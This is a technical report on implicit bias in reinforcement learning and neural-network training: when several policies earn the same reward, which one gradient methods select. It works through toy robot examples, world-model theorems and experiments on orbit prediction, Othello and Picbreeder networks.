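# When many policies are optimal, which one does gradient-based training select?

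## Why good training performance does not settle which policy is learned

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Often several policies, or ways of acting, earn the highest possible reward. An engineer who looks only at the reward cannot tell them apart, but they may behave differently outside the training environment or compute their answers differently internally. Which one the program learns depends on how it was trained, and proofs about optimal agents usually don't cover that.

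### Policies, return and gradients

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a robot at a junction can go left, go right or turn back. The left and right corridors both lead to a charger, which gives a reward of 1, and turning back gives 0. A policy for this robot is three probabilities, such as 50% left, 30% right and 20% back.

The return of a policy is the total reward it earns, averaged over chance. The robot's return is 0.8. In tasks with many steps researchers usually count later rewards for less: Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible return, here 0.2. (Some authors, among them Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, divide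 this by the best return to get a fraction. For the robot the two versions agree.)

The optimal set consists of all policies that reach the best return. For the robot, it contains every policy that never turns back, namely always left, always right, and any mixture of the two. A training objective with more than one best solution is called underdetermined.

Training usually changes a neural network's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves. The robot needs only three parameters, one score per action. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the three results. Gradient descent changes parameters in small steps in the direction that most reduces a loss, a measure of error. A policy gradient method instead moves them in the direction that most increases expected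 return. With softmax, the gradient for each action's score is the action's probability times its reward minus the current expected return. That gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1 for left, 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06 for right, and 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16 for back. One step therefore raises the scores for left and right and lowers the score for back.

KL divergence measures how far one policy is from another. For distributions p and q, the divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) under p. The divergence of "always left" from the robot's starting policy is log(1/0.5), about 0.69. The measure is not symmetric. The divergence of the starting policy from "always left" is infinite, because the starting policy sometimes goes right and "always left" gives that a probability of zero. The natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient, measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes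 rather than how much the parameters change.

### Three kinds of tie, and a near-tie

Two policies, such as "always left" and "always right", can act differently in training and still earn the same return. Anyone who watches the robot can see which one it has learned, but the reward record would be the same for both.

Policies can also agree in every situation that comes up in training and differ only in other situations. Suppose a lamp at the junction shows green throughout training. One policy goes left whatever the colour, and another goes left on green and turns back on red. Watching the robot in training cannot show which policy it has learned. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, study a tie of this sort, in which controllers that do equally well in training can differ when the system starts from a new state. This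 is the troublesome kind of tie for predicting a system's goals, since much of what we mean by a goal is how the system would act in circumstances it has not yet met.

The last kind of tie is between parameter settings that produce the same policy. Adding 5 to all three of the robot's scores, for example, does not change the softmax probabilities. Large networks have many more ways to change their parameters without changing the policy. Two networks that behave identically in every situation can still use different internal steps, and further training can then lead them to different policies. Some policies can also be produced by many more parameter settings than others, which might make them easier for training to find.

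Exact ties simplify the theory, but in practice one solution is often slightly worse than another, and training reaches the worse one first and stays there. Suppose the right corridor gives a reward of 0.95 instead of 1, and the robot starts with 1% left, 79% right and 20% back. "Always left" is now the only optimal policy. Müller and Cayci prove that under the natural policy gradient, run in infinitely small steps, the policy at time t maximizes return minus 1/t times its divergence from the starting policy. For a single decision, this means that each action's probability is its starting probability times e^(t × reward), rescaled so that the three add up to 1. By time 5 the robot goes right 98% of the time and almost never turns back, for a return of about 0.95. Left does not become more likely than right until about time 87. If training stopped at time 20, the robot would appear fully trained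 but would still mostly follow the second-best policy. This method would eventually reach the best policy, but others can settle on a second-best one permanently.

### Wentworth's selection theorems

Even if the reward does not determine which policy is learned, one might still hope to prove something that holds for any successful agent. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a research programme with this aim in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He defines a selection theorem as a result about which "type signatures" of agents a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process might be natural selection, machine learning or market competition. An agent's type signature covers its parts (such as a utility function or a model of the world), what passes between those parts, and how they correspond to the physical system that implements them.

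*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a beginner's guide to the programme, gives the example of a cleaning robot that prefers polished floors until it has polished one, and then prefers the floor without polish. It spends its day applying polish and removing it. A designer who keeps the prototypes that clean best will end up with robots whose preferences are consistent.

The coherence theorems are a related mathematical result. They assume that agents bet with some measurable resource, such as money. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every outcome and better in some. Any strategy that no other dominates is then equivalent to maximizing expected utility. This equivalence concerns only behaviour, so an agent can satisfy the theorems without storing anything like a utility function.

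Applying such a theorem to a trained agent can require extra premises, because Wentworth's definition is deliberately loose. A theorem can qualify without mentioning selection if it describes a property of optima, "broad" optima or "most" optima. In a companion post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth lists the premises missing from the coherence theorems: there must be enough strategies to choose from, the selection process must be able to find the dominating ones, and the theorem's assumptions must fit that process. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, comes closer to being about selection. In a long series of independent bets, agents that maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1, so after enough rounds they hold most of the money.

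In a review beneath Wentworth's post, a reader argues that leaving out the training process is a strength, because results that depend only on the performance measure should hold for any architecture or training method. The reviewer compares them to the classic computer science result that every program that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, whatever machine it runs on. The comparison is good, but it also shows the limitation of such results. Because the bound applies to every such program, it doesn't help predict which of several equally fast ones a programmer will write.

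### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Let X be some structure or behaviour, such as having a world model or pursuing a certain goal. Four different claims can hide behind the sentence "optimal agents have X":

- Some optimal agent has X.
- Every optimal agent has X.
- Most optimal agents have X.
- Training reaches an agent that has X.

Much of classical control theory shows only that some optimal agent has a given property. Nayebi makes this point about belief states, which are running estimates of facts an agent cannot observe directly. The classical theorems show that an optimal controller can work from a belief state, but not that it must.

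The existence of such an agent also doesn't mean that training will find it. The robot with two equally good corridors, for example, starts out going left 50% of the time, right 30% and back 20%. Always going left would be optimal, but training with the natural policy gradient does not arrive at that policy. Müller and Cayci prove that this method converges to the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the starting one, which for this robot means going left 62.5% of the time and right 37.5%.

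Training sometimes moves away from an optimum. *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (2024) studies Q-learning, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action and usually follows only part of the gradient of its error. The paper maps the landscape that this update effectively descends and finds that a global minimum of the loss can become a saddle point there, which the updates move away from in some directions. The effect appeared in a two-parameter model and in a neural network, but the theoretical explanation covers only two dimensions.

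A claim about every optimal agent is far more useful. If all of them have X and training reaches an optimum, the trained agent has X, regardless of how training went. The better theorems of this type don't require an optimal agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025), for example, assumes only a bound on regret over a sufficiently varied set of goals. But these theorems don't settle how the robot responds to a red lamp because, as Nayebi notes, they cannot force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

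Claims about most agents depend on what one counts. Wentworth's companion post mentions theorems by the researcher Alexander Turner showing that, given some assumptions about the environment, the optimal strategies for most goals involve gaining power. This is a count of goals, but an engineer who trains one network on one reward function is not drawing a goal at random. To apply the count to that network, one would need a reason to think that training produces goals in roughly the same proportions. The same problem arises if one counts policies or parameter settings.

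### What a claim about training has to add

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some optimal solutions rather than others, although nothing in the objective favours them. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that the subject drew interest because large networks have many solutions that fit the training data, most of which do badly on new data, yet gradient-based training tends to find ones that do well. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that whether a given bias helps depends on the data and the architecture.

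Zhao gives an example small enough to work by hand. The task is to find two non-negative numbers with x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. The loss is half the squared error, and it is zero at every point on a line segment. Gradient descent from (0, 0) follows a straight line, because every step is a multiple of (1, 2), the coefficients in the equation. It meets the segment at (1/5, 2/5). A second run uses the same loss as a function of x₁ and x₂, but the program adjusts y₁ and y₂, where x₁ = y₁² and x₂ = y₂², and both x's start at a tiny positive value. Each x now grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and x₂ has twice the proportional growth rate of x₁. If both start at 0.0001, x₂ gets close to 0.5 while x₁ has only reached about 0.007. As the starting value shrinks towards zero, the endpoint tends to (0, 1/2).

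A claim about which solution training reaches must specify the network's architecture, which does on a large scale what the squaring does here. It must also specify the starting point, because in linear regression gradient descent ends at whichever perfect solution is closest to where it began (*Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint*, 2021). The update rule matters too. Soudry and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, point out that the bias they derive is specific to gradient descent and changes under Adam, a popular method that adapts its step sizes. Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, add that changing a setting of the same algorithm can also change the bias. The claim must describe the data as well, because in the control problems of Razin and colleagues, how well a controller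 handles new starting states depends on how much the system explores from the states used in training. Finally, it must give the stopping time, as the near-tie between the corridors shows.

Few results show both that training a realistic network succeeds and which solution it reaches. Proofs that training succeeds typically track the loss. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) observes that they do not address which of the many minima training reaches. Many theorems about implicit bias instead assume that training converges to a perfect solution, and then work out which one. The same paper criticizes most of these analyses for proceeding case by case.

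### Nine cases

This report therefore works through nine cases, which cover most of what researchers know about the subject. The first compares proofs that capable agents need world models with what trained networks contain. The next three are a choice between two equally good actions, linear control from unfamiliar starting states, and a comparison of random search with gradient descent. Two more involve agents in simple environments, first in CoinRun and mazes, where two goals earned the same reward, and then in a gridworld, where an agent learns in stages. Another two involve language models, fine-tuned by reward or by example in one case and on bad advice in the other. The last case is forecasts of the motives of advanced models. For each case, the report covers what decided between the solutions, how good the evidence for that is, and how far it helps to predict what goals a trained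 system will have.

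## World models: what the proofs require and what trained networks contain

In planning research, a "world model" is anything that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A robot with such a model can predict what pushing a door would do before it pushes. Recent theorems conclude that agents that succeed at a wide enough range of tasks must encode a world model, although some roboticists have argued that intelligent machines can do without one and simply react to what they sense. If the theorems are right, training will produce a world model whichever of these successful policies it selects. But "encode" has a weak meaning in the proofs, and experiments on trained networks show how much the networks can differ while still meeting it.

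### Turning competence into bets

Nayebi starts from goals that force an agent to bet. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot has to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. It meets its goal if it pressed the left button and the door opens at most five times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opens more than five times. The right button is the better choice, with an 85% chance of success against 15%.

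Suppose the robot presses the wrong button with probability w, and let the margin m be the distance between the better button's chance and one half. The robot's regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance, is then w × 4m/(1 + 2m). In the example m is 0.35, so regret is about 0.82w. A robot with regret below 5% on this goal must therefore press the wrong button less than about 6% of the time.

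The experimenter can then estimate the probability from the robot's bets alone by replacing "five" with each number from 0 to 10. A robot that always bets well answers "more than" for 0 to 6 and "at most" for 7 to 10. That makes seven "more than" answers, so the estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, close to the true 0.7. With goals of 100 pushes, the same calculation gives 0.695.

The theorem covers every combination of state, action and next state. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change. The policy may be random, and regret only has to be low on average over the whole family of goals. The average error of the extracted probabilities is then at most

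t/√n + r/c,

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts in each goal (ten pushes in the first example) and r is the average regret. The numbers t and c depend on a cutoff g, between 0 and one half, which separates clear bets from nearly even ones: c = 4g/(1 + 2g) and t = √((1 + 2g)/(1 − 2g)). The term t/√n allows for the nearly even bets, where a wrong answer costs so little that low regret cannot rule it out. The term r/c allows for mistakes on clear bets.

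When g is 0.25, c is about 0.67 and t is about 1.73. An agent with 1% average regret on goals of 10,000 attempts must have its transition probabilities right to within about 0.03 on average. For goals of 100 attempts, the same two terms come to 0.19, which is a weak guarantee.

### Memory and modularity

Most agents see only part of their surroundings. For these agents, Nayebi uses bets on what the agent would observe after a given series of actions, and calls the full list of probabilities for these observations the predictive state. Simple bets for or against an observation reveal only whether its probability is above or below one half, because an agent that bets perfectly makes the same choice at 0.6 as at 0.9. To recover the number itself, an experimenter can offer a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance.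 With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05.

The argument for memory is similar. Suppose two pasts can leave the robot facing the same blank corridor. After one, the charger is ahead with probability 75%, and after the other, with probability 25%. If the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two pasts, it must bet the same way after both. Whichever way it bets, its chance of success averages 50% when 75% was possible, a regret of one third. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two pasts.

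When the tasks fall into groups, the same reasoning shows that memory must keep the distinctions each group needs. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. The same neurons could hold all the distinctions, so it does not require separate modules. If conditions shift in a way that reverses the best bet, memory must also track the shift. In the version published in August 2026, Nayebi compares variables that track such shifts to "functional primitives of emotion", referring to what the variables do rather than to feelings.

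One corollary nearly predicts which solution training will reach. It shows that two agents whose regret tends to zero on the same tasks must have memories that match, up to relabelling, provided neither memory holds distinctions the tasks don't need. Low regret doesn't guarantee this condition. If lamp colour is irrelevant to the tasks, a robot that remembers the colour of every lamp it has passed gets the same reward as one that forgets, so whether a trained robot remembers the colours depends on the training.

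### How the error depends on skill and on the length of goals

Nayebi's proof builds on one by Richens and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models*, which uses the same kind of either-or goals with stricter assumptions. Their agent follows a deterministic policy in a fully visible environment. For every goal made of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is a worst-case failure rate. (The proof needs this only for a small subset of the goals.) If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the extracted value is at most

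√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an even chance, with δ at 10% and n at 100, the limit is about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same limit once n reaches about 890. Longer goals can therefore make up for a much lower success rate. They don't do this in Nayebi's bound, because the term r/c stays the same however long the goals are. This limitation comes from assuming only low average regret.

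Both guarantees are weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, and δ is again 10% and n is 100, the permitted error is nearly five times that probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely at every goal length tested, so the worst-case guarantee gave no useful bound on the error. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. This fits Nayebi's later finding that low average regret is enough. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent skilled only at goals one step ahead need not encode the transition probabilities at all.

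Their paper left open what happens when agents see only part of the environment. Nayebi answers this question, as does Cifuentes (2026) in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Nayebi notes that Cifuentes keeps the goals fully observable.

### Recoverable information is not yet a mechanism

The extraction procedures use only the agent's choices, so two networks with the same policy yield the same world model, however they compute their answers. The robot at the door could look up which button to press in a table of eleven entries, with "more than" in the first seven and "at most" in the rest. An experimenter would still recover 0.65 from it, though no part of the robot predicts what the door will do.

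In the 20-state environment, a table for goals of 50 attempts would need about 100,000 entries, which a computer can easily store. Realistic environments are far too big for tables, and a network with limited capacity might do better to store each probability once and reuse it. This is a plausible assumption about architecture and training, but neither theorem establishes it.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. To show that the agent uses it, a researcher has to alter the part of the network that seems to represent the door and check whether the robot then acts as if the door had changed.

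The theorems may also not apply to a given network. A robot trained only to reach its charger has never had to bet on doors, so its perfect return does not limit its regret on such bets. Similarly, if a network is trained to predict the next item in a sequence, a low training loss does not establish its regret on the diagnostic goals, which would have to be measured separately.

The proofs are even less useful for predicting what a system will want. In both, the goal is an input that the agent receives, so two agents that predict the world equally well can pursue opposite goals.

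### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Experiments on trained networks often test for more than a planner's world model. The term is loose enough to allow this. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. A network that predicts planets' next positions already has much of what Richens and colleagues mean. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether such a network had also learned the masses, distances and velocities that explain the motion in Newton's mechanics, and whether it would use them in a new task.

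A transformer with 109 million parameters, the same type of network behind most language models, learned to predict positions in simulated solar systems. Its training data contained ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets. In unfamiliar solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

Researchers often look for a world model by training a probe, a simple program that reads the state from a network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues argue that probes cannot settle which description of the state a network uses, since several may be readable at once. They instead trained copies of the network further on 100 small tasks and tested how the copies generalized. Each task had 100 examples, and the right answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state. A network that organizes its input by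 that state should give similar answers for similar states in every task. The copies often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

The network did no better with gravity itself. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network on thousands of simulated systems to predict this force, then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of predictions, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. As a control, they used a simple method that received the true state and copied the answers of the two most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law from this method's predictions all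 five times.

The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look, and they do not show that the network applies five laws. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits those predictions well, so the search fitted different noise each time. The control is also limited evidence, because it had the true state from the outset. Its success shows that the task is easy for a learner that already has the state, and that the transformer's difficulty was finding it.

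Another objection is that the network had little chance of learning the force on a planet from the orbits it was trained on. That force is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly answer this. In the formula test, they had supplied two true force values for each test system, which left only the dependence on distance to fill in. They also trained a new network on ten million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion depends on both masses. The results were just as poor, and the search now produced a formula in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

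Architecture can change the outcome. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, using a network with his laws of motion built in. They also gave three 2025 language models ten force values from each of five solar systems, without saying the numbers were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. The predictions were mostly poor, but the test was small and current models are much stronger.

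The clearest evidence of what the networks had learned instead comes from the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from the moves so far, and each network's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. They set small tasks that assigned a random label to each board position, and checked whether a network gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. Mamba, a design that carries a running memory from move to move, improved from 0.30 to 0.68 with training.

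A network trained to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places, but the reconstructed board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. All five kinds of network also treated two different boards more alike if the boards had the same legal moves. The networks sorted boards largely by their legal moves, which were what the training objective tested.

They had still learned a good deal about the board. Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy at a new task, judging which colour had more pieces, from 75% to 96%. The networks had a partial, uneven world model, and how uneven it was depended on the architecture. In a simpler game, in which a piece moves along a line of five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike, while an older type of network with a running memory scored 0.78. A transformer can consult every earlier move at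 each step, so it may have less need to keep a summary of the current position.

So the network performed almost perfectly in training without learning a Newtonian solution. Vafa and colleagues did not have a transformer of the same size that predicted orbits equally well using masses and forces, so it remains possible that the network could not implement such a solution, rather than that training passed one over.

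### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison, though for a much smaller problem. It draws on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. A visitor picked favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary program made the next generation by randomly altering the networks behind those favourites, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, and visitors followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

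Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network that draws the skull into a standard layered network that produces exactly the same picture. They then trained the same architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to match the skull pixel by pixel. The two pictures look identical. Since the evolved weights reproduce the target with zero error, the parameter space contains a solution at least as good as the one gradient descent found.

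The picture shows the network's response to every pixel position, and each neuron's activity can be drawn the same way, so a reader can follow the whole computation by eye. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts. Different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the computation uses 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are patchworks of irregular shapes, and the left and right halves do not match until the final output.

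In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorts the picture in some meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side.

They call the trained network's organization fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts do the same job, one for each side of the skull, and entangled because jobs that should be independent interfere with each other. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, which they call a "unified factored representation".

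Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network is as organized as the evolved one along combinations of neurons rather than single ones. They redrew each layer along the directions in which its activity varies most, and shifted many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still broke up, and the evolved network's still varied sensibly. The unusual mix of functions that the evolved neurons compute doesn't explain the disorder, since ordinary networks trained on the same pictures were just as disorganized. Kumar and colleagues judged what counts as organized mostly by looking at pictures, and the paper shows selected examples, but they published all the weight changes.

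A more serious difficulty is that the two networks were selected differently. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours tidy networks because visitors chose among randomly altered offspring, so a network did well if small changes to it gave pictures that people liked. Picbreeder therefore rewarded a property that differs between the two skull networks and that the pixel-matching loss does not measure. This makes the comparison a poor test of evolution against gradient descent, but it is still good evidence that a loss can leave a network's internal organization undetermined.

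The order of learning probably mattered too. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, well before anything looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent was instead trained to match the finished picture from the start. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to match a fixed target picture with no human choosing. It produced networks with far more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target is more responsible than gradients themselves, and Kumar and colleagues blame only "conventional" gradient descent. They did not test whether training on many skulls or penalizing complexity would produce a tidier network.

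Gradient descent also failed on the skull's original evolved wiring, before the conversion to layers, even though that wiring suited the organized solution. All three attempts started from random weights, got stuck and never drew the skull.

The weight changes also suggest that the two skull networks would behave differently after further training. One possible difference is in catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* also studies Picbreeder's networks and finds that the tidy ones forget less. If the same is true of larger systems, testing a model's behaviour before further training would not be enough to predict its behaviour afterwards.

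Whether these findings extend to large systems is still mostly conjecture. Kumar and colleagues cite oddities such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. GPT-3's errors might have come from separate, duplicated machinery for addition, but a few wrong answers can have many causes, and GPT-4's correct answers do not show that the machinery has become unified. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), another study of Picbreeder's networks, notes that there is no practical way to picture a language model's responses across all possible inputs. The method that makes the skull easy to inspect therefore cannot be used on language models, where the answer would matter most.

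In these small networks, though, gradient descent fairly clearly did not favour a well-structured solution just because one existed. With random starting weights and a single fixed picture to match, it reached a disorganized solution for the skull, the butterfly and the apple, although each picture also had an organized solution with zero error.

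## Two equally good actions: how the update rule decides

The robot at the junction initially goes left 50% of the time, right 30% and back 20%. The left and right corridors are each worth 1. The natural policy gradient preserves the 5:3 ratio of left to right, so the robot ends up going left 62.5% of the time and right 37.5%. Under the plain policy gradient, it ends up always going left. Both methods start from the same policy, maximize the same objective and reach the best possible return, so the difference must come from the update rule.

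### The plain policy gradient favours the leader

The scores for left, right and back are θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, and the matching probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. We assume for now that the program knows the exact gradient and takes infinitely small steps, so each score changes at a rate equal to its gradient. Going left or right earns 1 and turning back earns 0, so the expected return is 1 − p₃. Each good action earns p₃ more than the expected return, and this difference is also the regret. The gradient for a good action's score is this difference times the action's probability, so left's score grows at rate p₁p₃ and right's at rate p₂p₃. Left's score grows faster only because the robot already goes left more often.

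The quantity exp(−θ₁) shrinks at rate exp(−θ₁) × p₁p₃. Since p₁ = exp(θ₁)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the three scores, exp(−θ₁) and exp(θ₁) cancel, and the rate is p₃/Z. The same calculation for exp(−θ₂) gives the same rate, so the difference between the two quantities never changes. If the starting scores are the logarithms of the starting probabilities, the quantities begin at 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33, and they stay about 1.33 apart.

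Both exp(−θ₁) and exp(−θ₂) keep shrinking while any regret remains, but neither can fall below zero. In the limit, exp(−θ₁) approaches 0 and exp(−θ₂) approaches 1.33. Left's score therefore grows without bound while right's levels off at log 0.75, and the policy tends to (1, 0, 0). The robot would keep using both corridors only if their starting probabilities were exactly equal.

We can work out the speed of this process because the three rates of change add up to zero, which keeps the product of the three exponentials at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Late in training, exp(θ₂) is about 0.75, so exp(θ₃) is about 0.04/A, where A = exp(θ₁), and Z is about A. The regret is therefore about 0.04/A², and the probability of going right is about 0.75/A. A grows at a rate of about A times the regret, or 0.04/A, so A² ≈ 0.08t. The regret is then about 1/(2t), and the probability of going right is about 2.65/√t.

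Solving the equations numerically confirms both rates:

| Time | Left | Right | Back (regret) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.812 | 0.182 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.075 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 0.00005 |

At time 100, exp(−θ₁) is 0.385 and exp(−θ₂) is 1.718, still 1.333 apart. The robot already earns 99.4% of the possible reward, but it still goes right on 18% of its trips. Left's share of the successful trips has risen from 62.5% to 82%, which is about half of the total shift. The return will barely change during the other half, so an engineer who watched only the return would miss it.

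### The natural policy gradient keeps the starting ratio

A natural gradient method multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how much the policy changes when the parameters move. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, point out that there is no single natural gradient, because there are several ways to measure change in a policy. For a single decision, the usual measure is the one KL divergence gives for very small changes.

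With one score per action, this matrix cancels the factor that favoured left. Each score now changes at a rate equal to its action's reward minus the expected return, no longer multiplied by the action's probability. The scores for left and right grow equally fast, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at 5 to 3. By time 5 the policy is (0.624, 0.374, 0.002), and it converges to 62.5% left (0.5/0.8) and 37.5% right (0.3/0.8). Larger steps do not change this as long as the gradient is exact, because each update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

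Convergence proofs for the two methods don't show the difference, because they hold whichever corridor the robot ends up preferring. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that both methods reach the best return with exact gradients. It also proves that the natural gradient needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to bring regret below ε.

### Tasks with many steps

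*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) took a first step towards a general result. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much reward each action leads to. In the simplest case, where every state has its own scores, the paper's actor update is the natural policy gradient. Training starts from a policy that gives every action equal probability.

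Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Hu and colleagues compare the policy in training with the highest-entropy optimal policy, which in every state chooses evenly among the optimal actions. They take the KL divergence of this reference policy from the current one, averaged over the states that the reference policy visits. With high probability, it never exceeds

ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²

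at any point in training. Here k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. (Müller and Cayci describe k as the number of training steps, but in the theorem it is the number of actions, so the bound does not grow as training continues.) The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of the state's features.

The divergence would be infinite if the robot gave up one of the optimal actions entirely, so the bound guarantees that it keeps trying all of them. Hu and colleagues use this to show that the method explores enough without added randomness. But the bound is very loose. With three actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 101, and at a single junction a robot that went right once in 10⁸⁸ trips would satisfy it. Even the plain policy gradient, which drives the probability of going right to zero, would stay within the bound until about time 10¹⁷⁷.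 Hu and colleagues call this a "weak" implicit bias, meaning that training stays within some distance of a solution but may not reach it.

Müller and Cayci identify the limit for the natural gradient in continuous time. It is the optimal policy nearest to the starting one, under a distance they call the Kakade divergence. For a given policy, this distance is the KL divergence of that policy from the starting policy in each state, averaged over states according to how much time the given policy spends in each, with later steps counting for less. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a starting policy that gives every action some chance, and an environment in which the robot can reach every state. They also extend the theorem to other ways of measuring change in a policy, each with its own nearest optimum.

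Because of the weighting by time, the nearest optimal policy can differ from the highest-entropy one in the bound above. Suppose each corridor now leads to a room with ten doors. Behind every good door is a charger with a reward of 1, but the left room has five good doors and the right room only one. The robot starts by choosing uniformly at random between the corridors and among the doors. Once it has learned which doors are good, it earns the same reward on either side, so the highest-entropy optimal policy takes each corridor half the time. The nearest optimal policy favours the left corridor because the robot has to change less in the left room, where half its initial choices were already right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem gives odds of 5^0.9 to 1 for going left, so the robot ends up going left about 81% of the time.

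This happens because trips to the left succeed more often early in training, so the robot learns to prefer that corridor. By the time it has learned which door works on the right, the two corridors are equally good and nothing undoes the preference. Similarly, if two goals would eventually earn the same reward, training might favour the one the system can pursue well near the start. This is a guess from a very simple model, but researchers could test it, since they can measure early competence before training ends.

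### Learning from samples

Most programs don't have the exact gradient, so they try an action, observe the reward and update. In the algorithm that *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses, the score of the action just tried rises by the step size times (1 − its probability) times the reward. Every other action's score falls by the step size times that action's probability times the reward. With a step size of 1, a first trip to the left raises left's score by 0.5 and lowers right's by 0.3. A first trip to the right raises right's by 0.7 and lowers left's by 0.5. On average, left gains 0.1 and right 0.06, which matches the exact gradient. But a few early trips to the right can put right in the lead, so left's head start improves its odds of winning but no longer guarantees it.

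The same paper proves that this algorithm finds the best action with probability 1, with any constant step size. The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, and the paper leaves ties as an open problem. The paper also notes that even with exact gradients, almost no starting point leads to a final policy that mixes several actions. This agrees with the robot example, where the final policy is mixed only if the starting probabilities are exactly equal.

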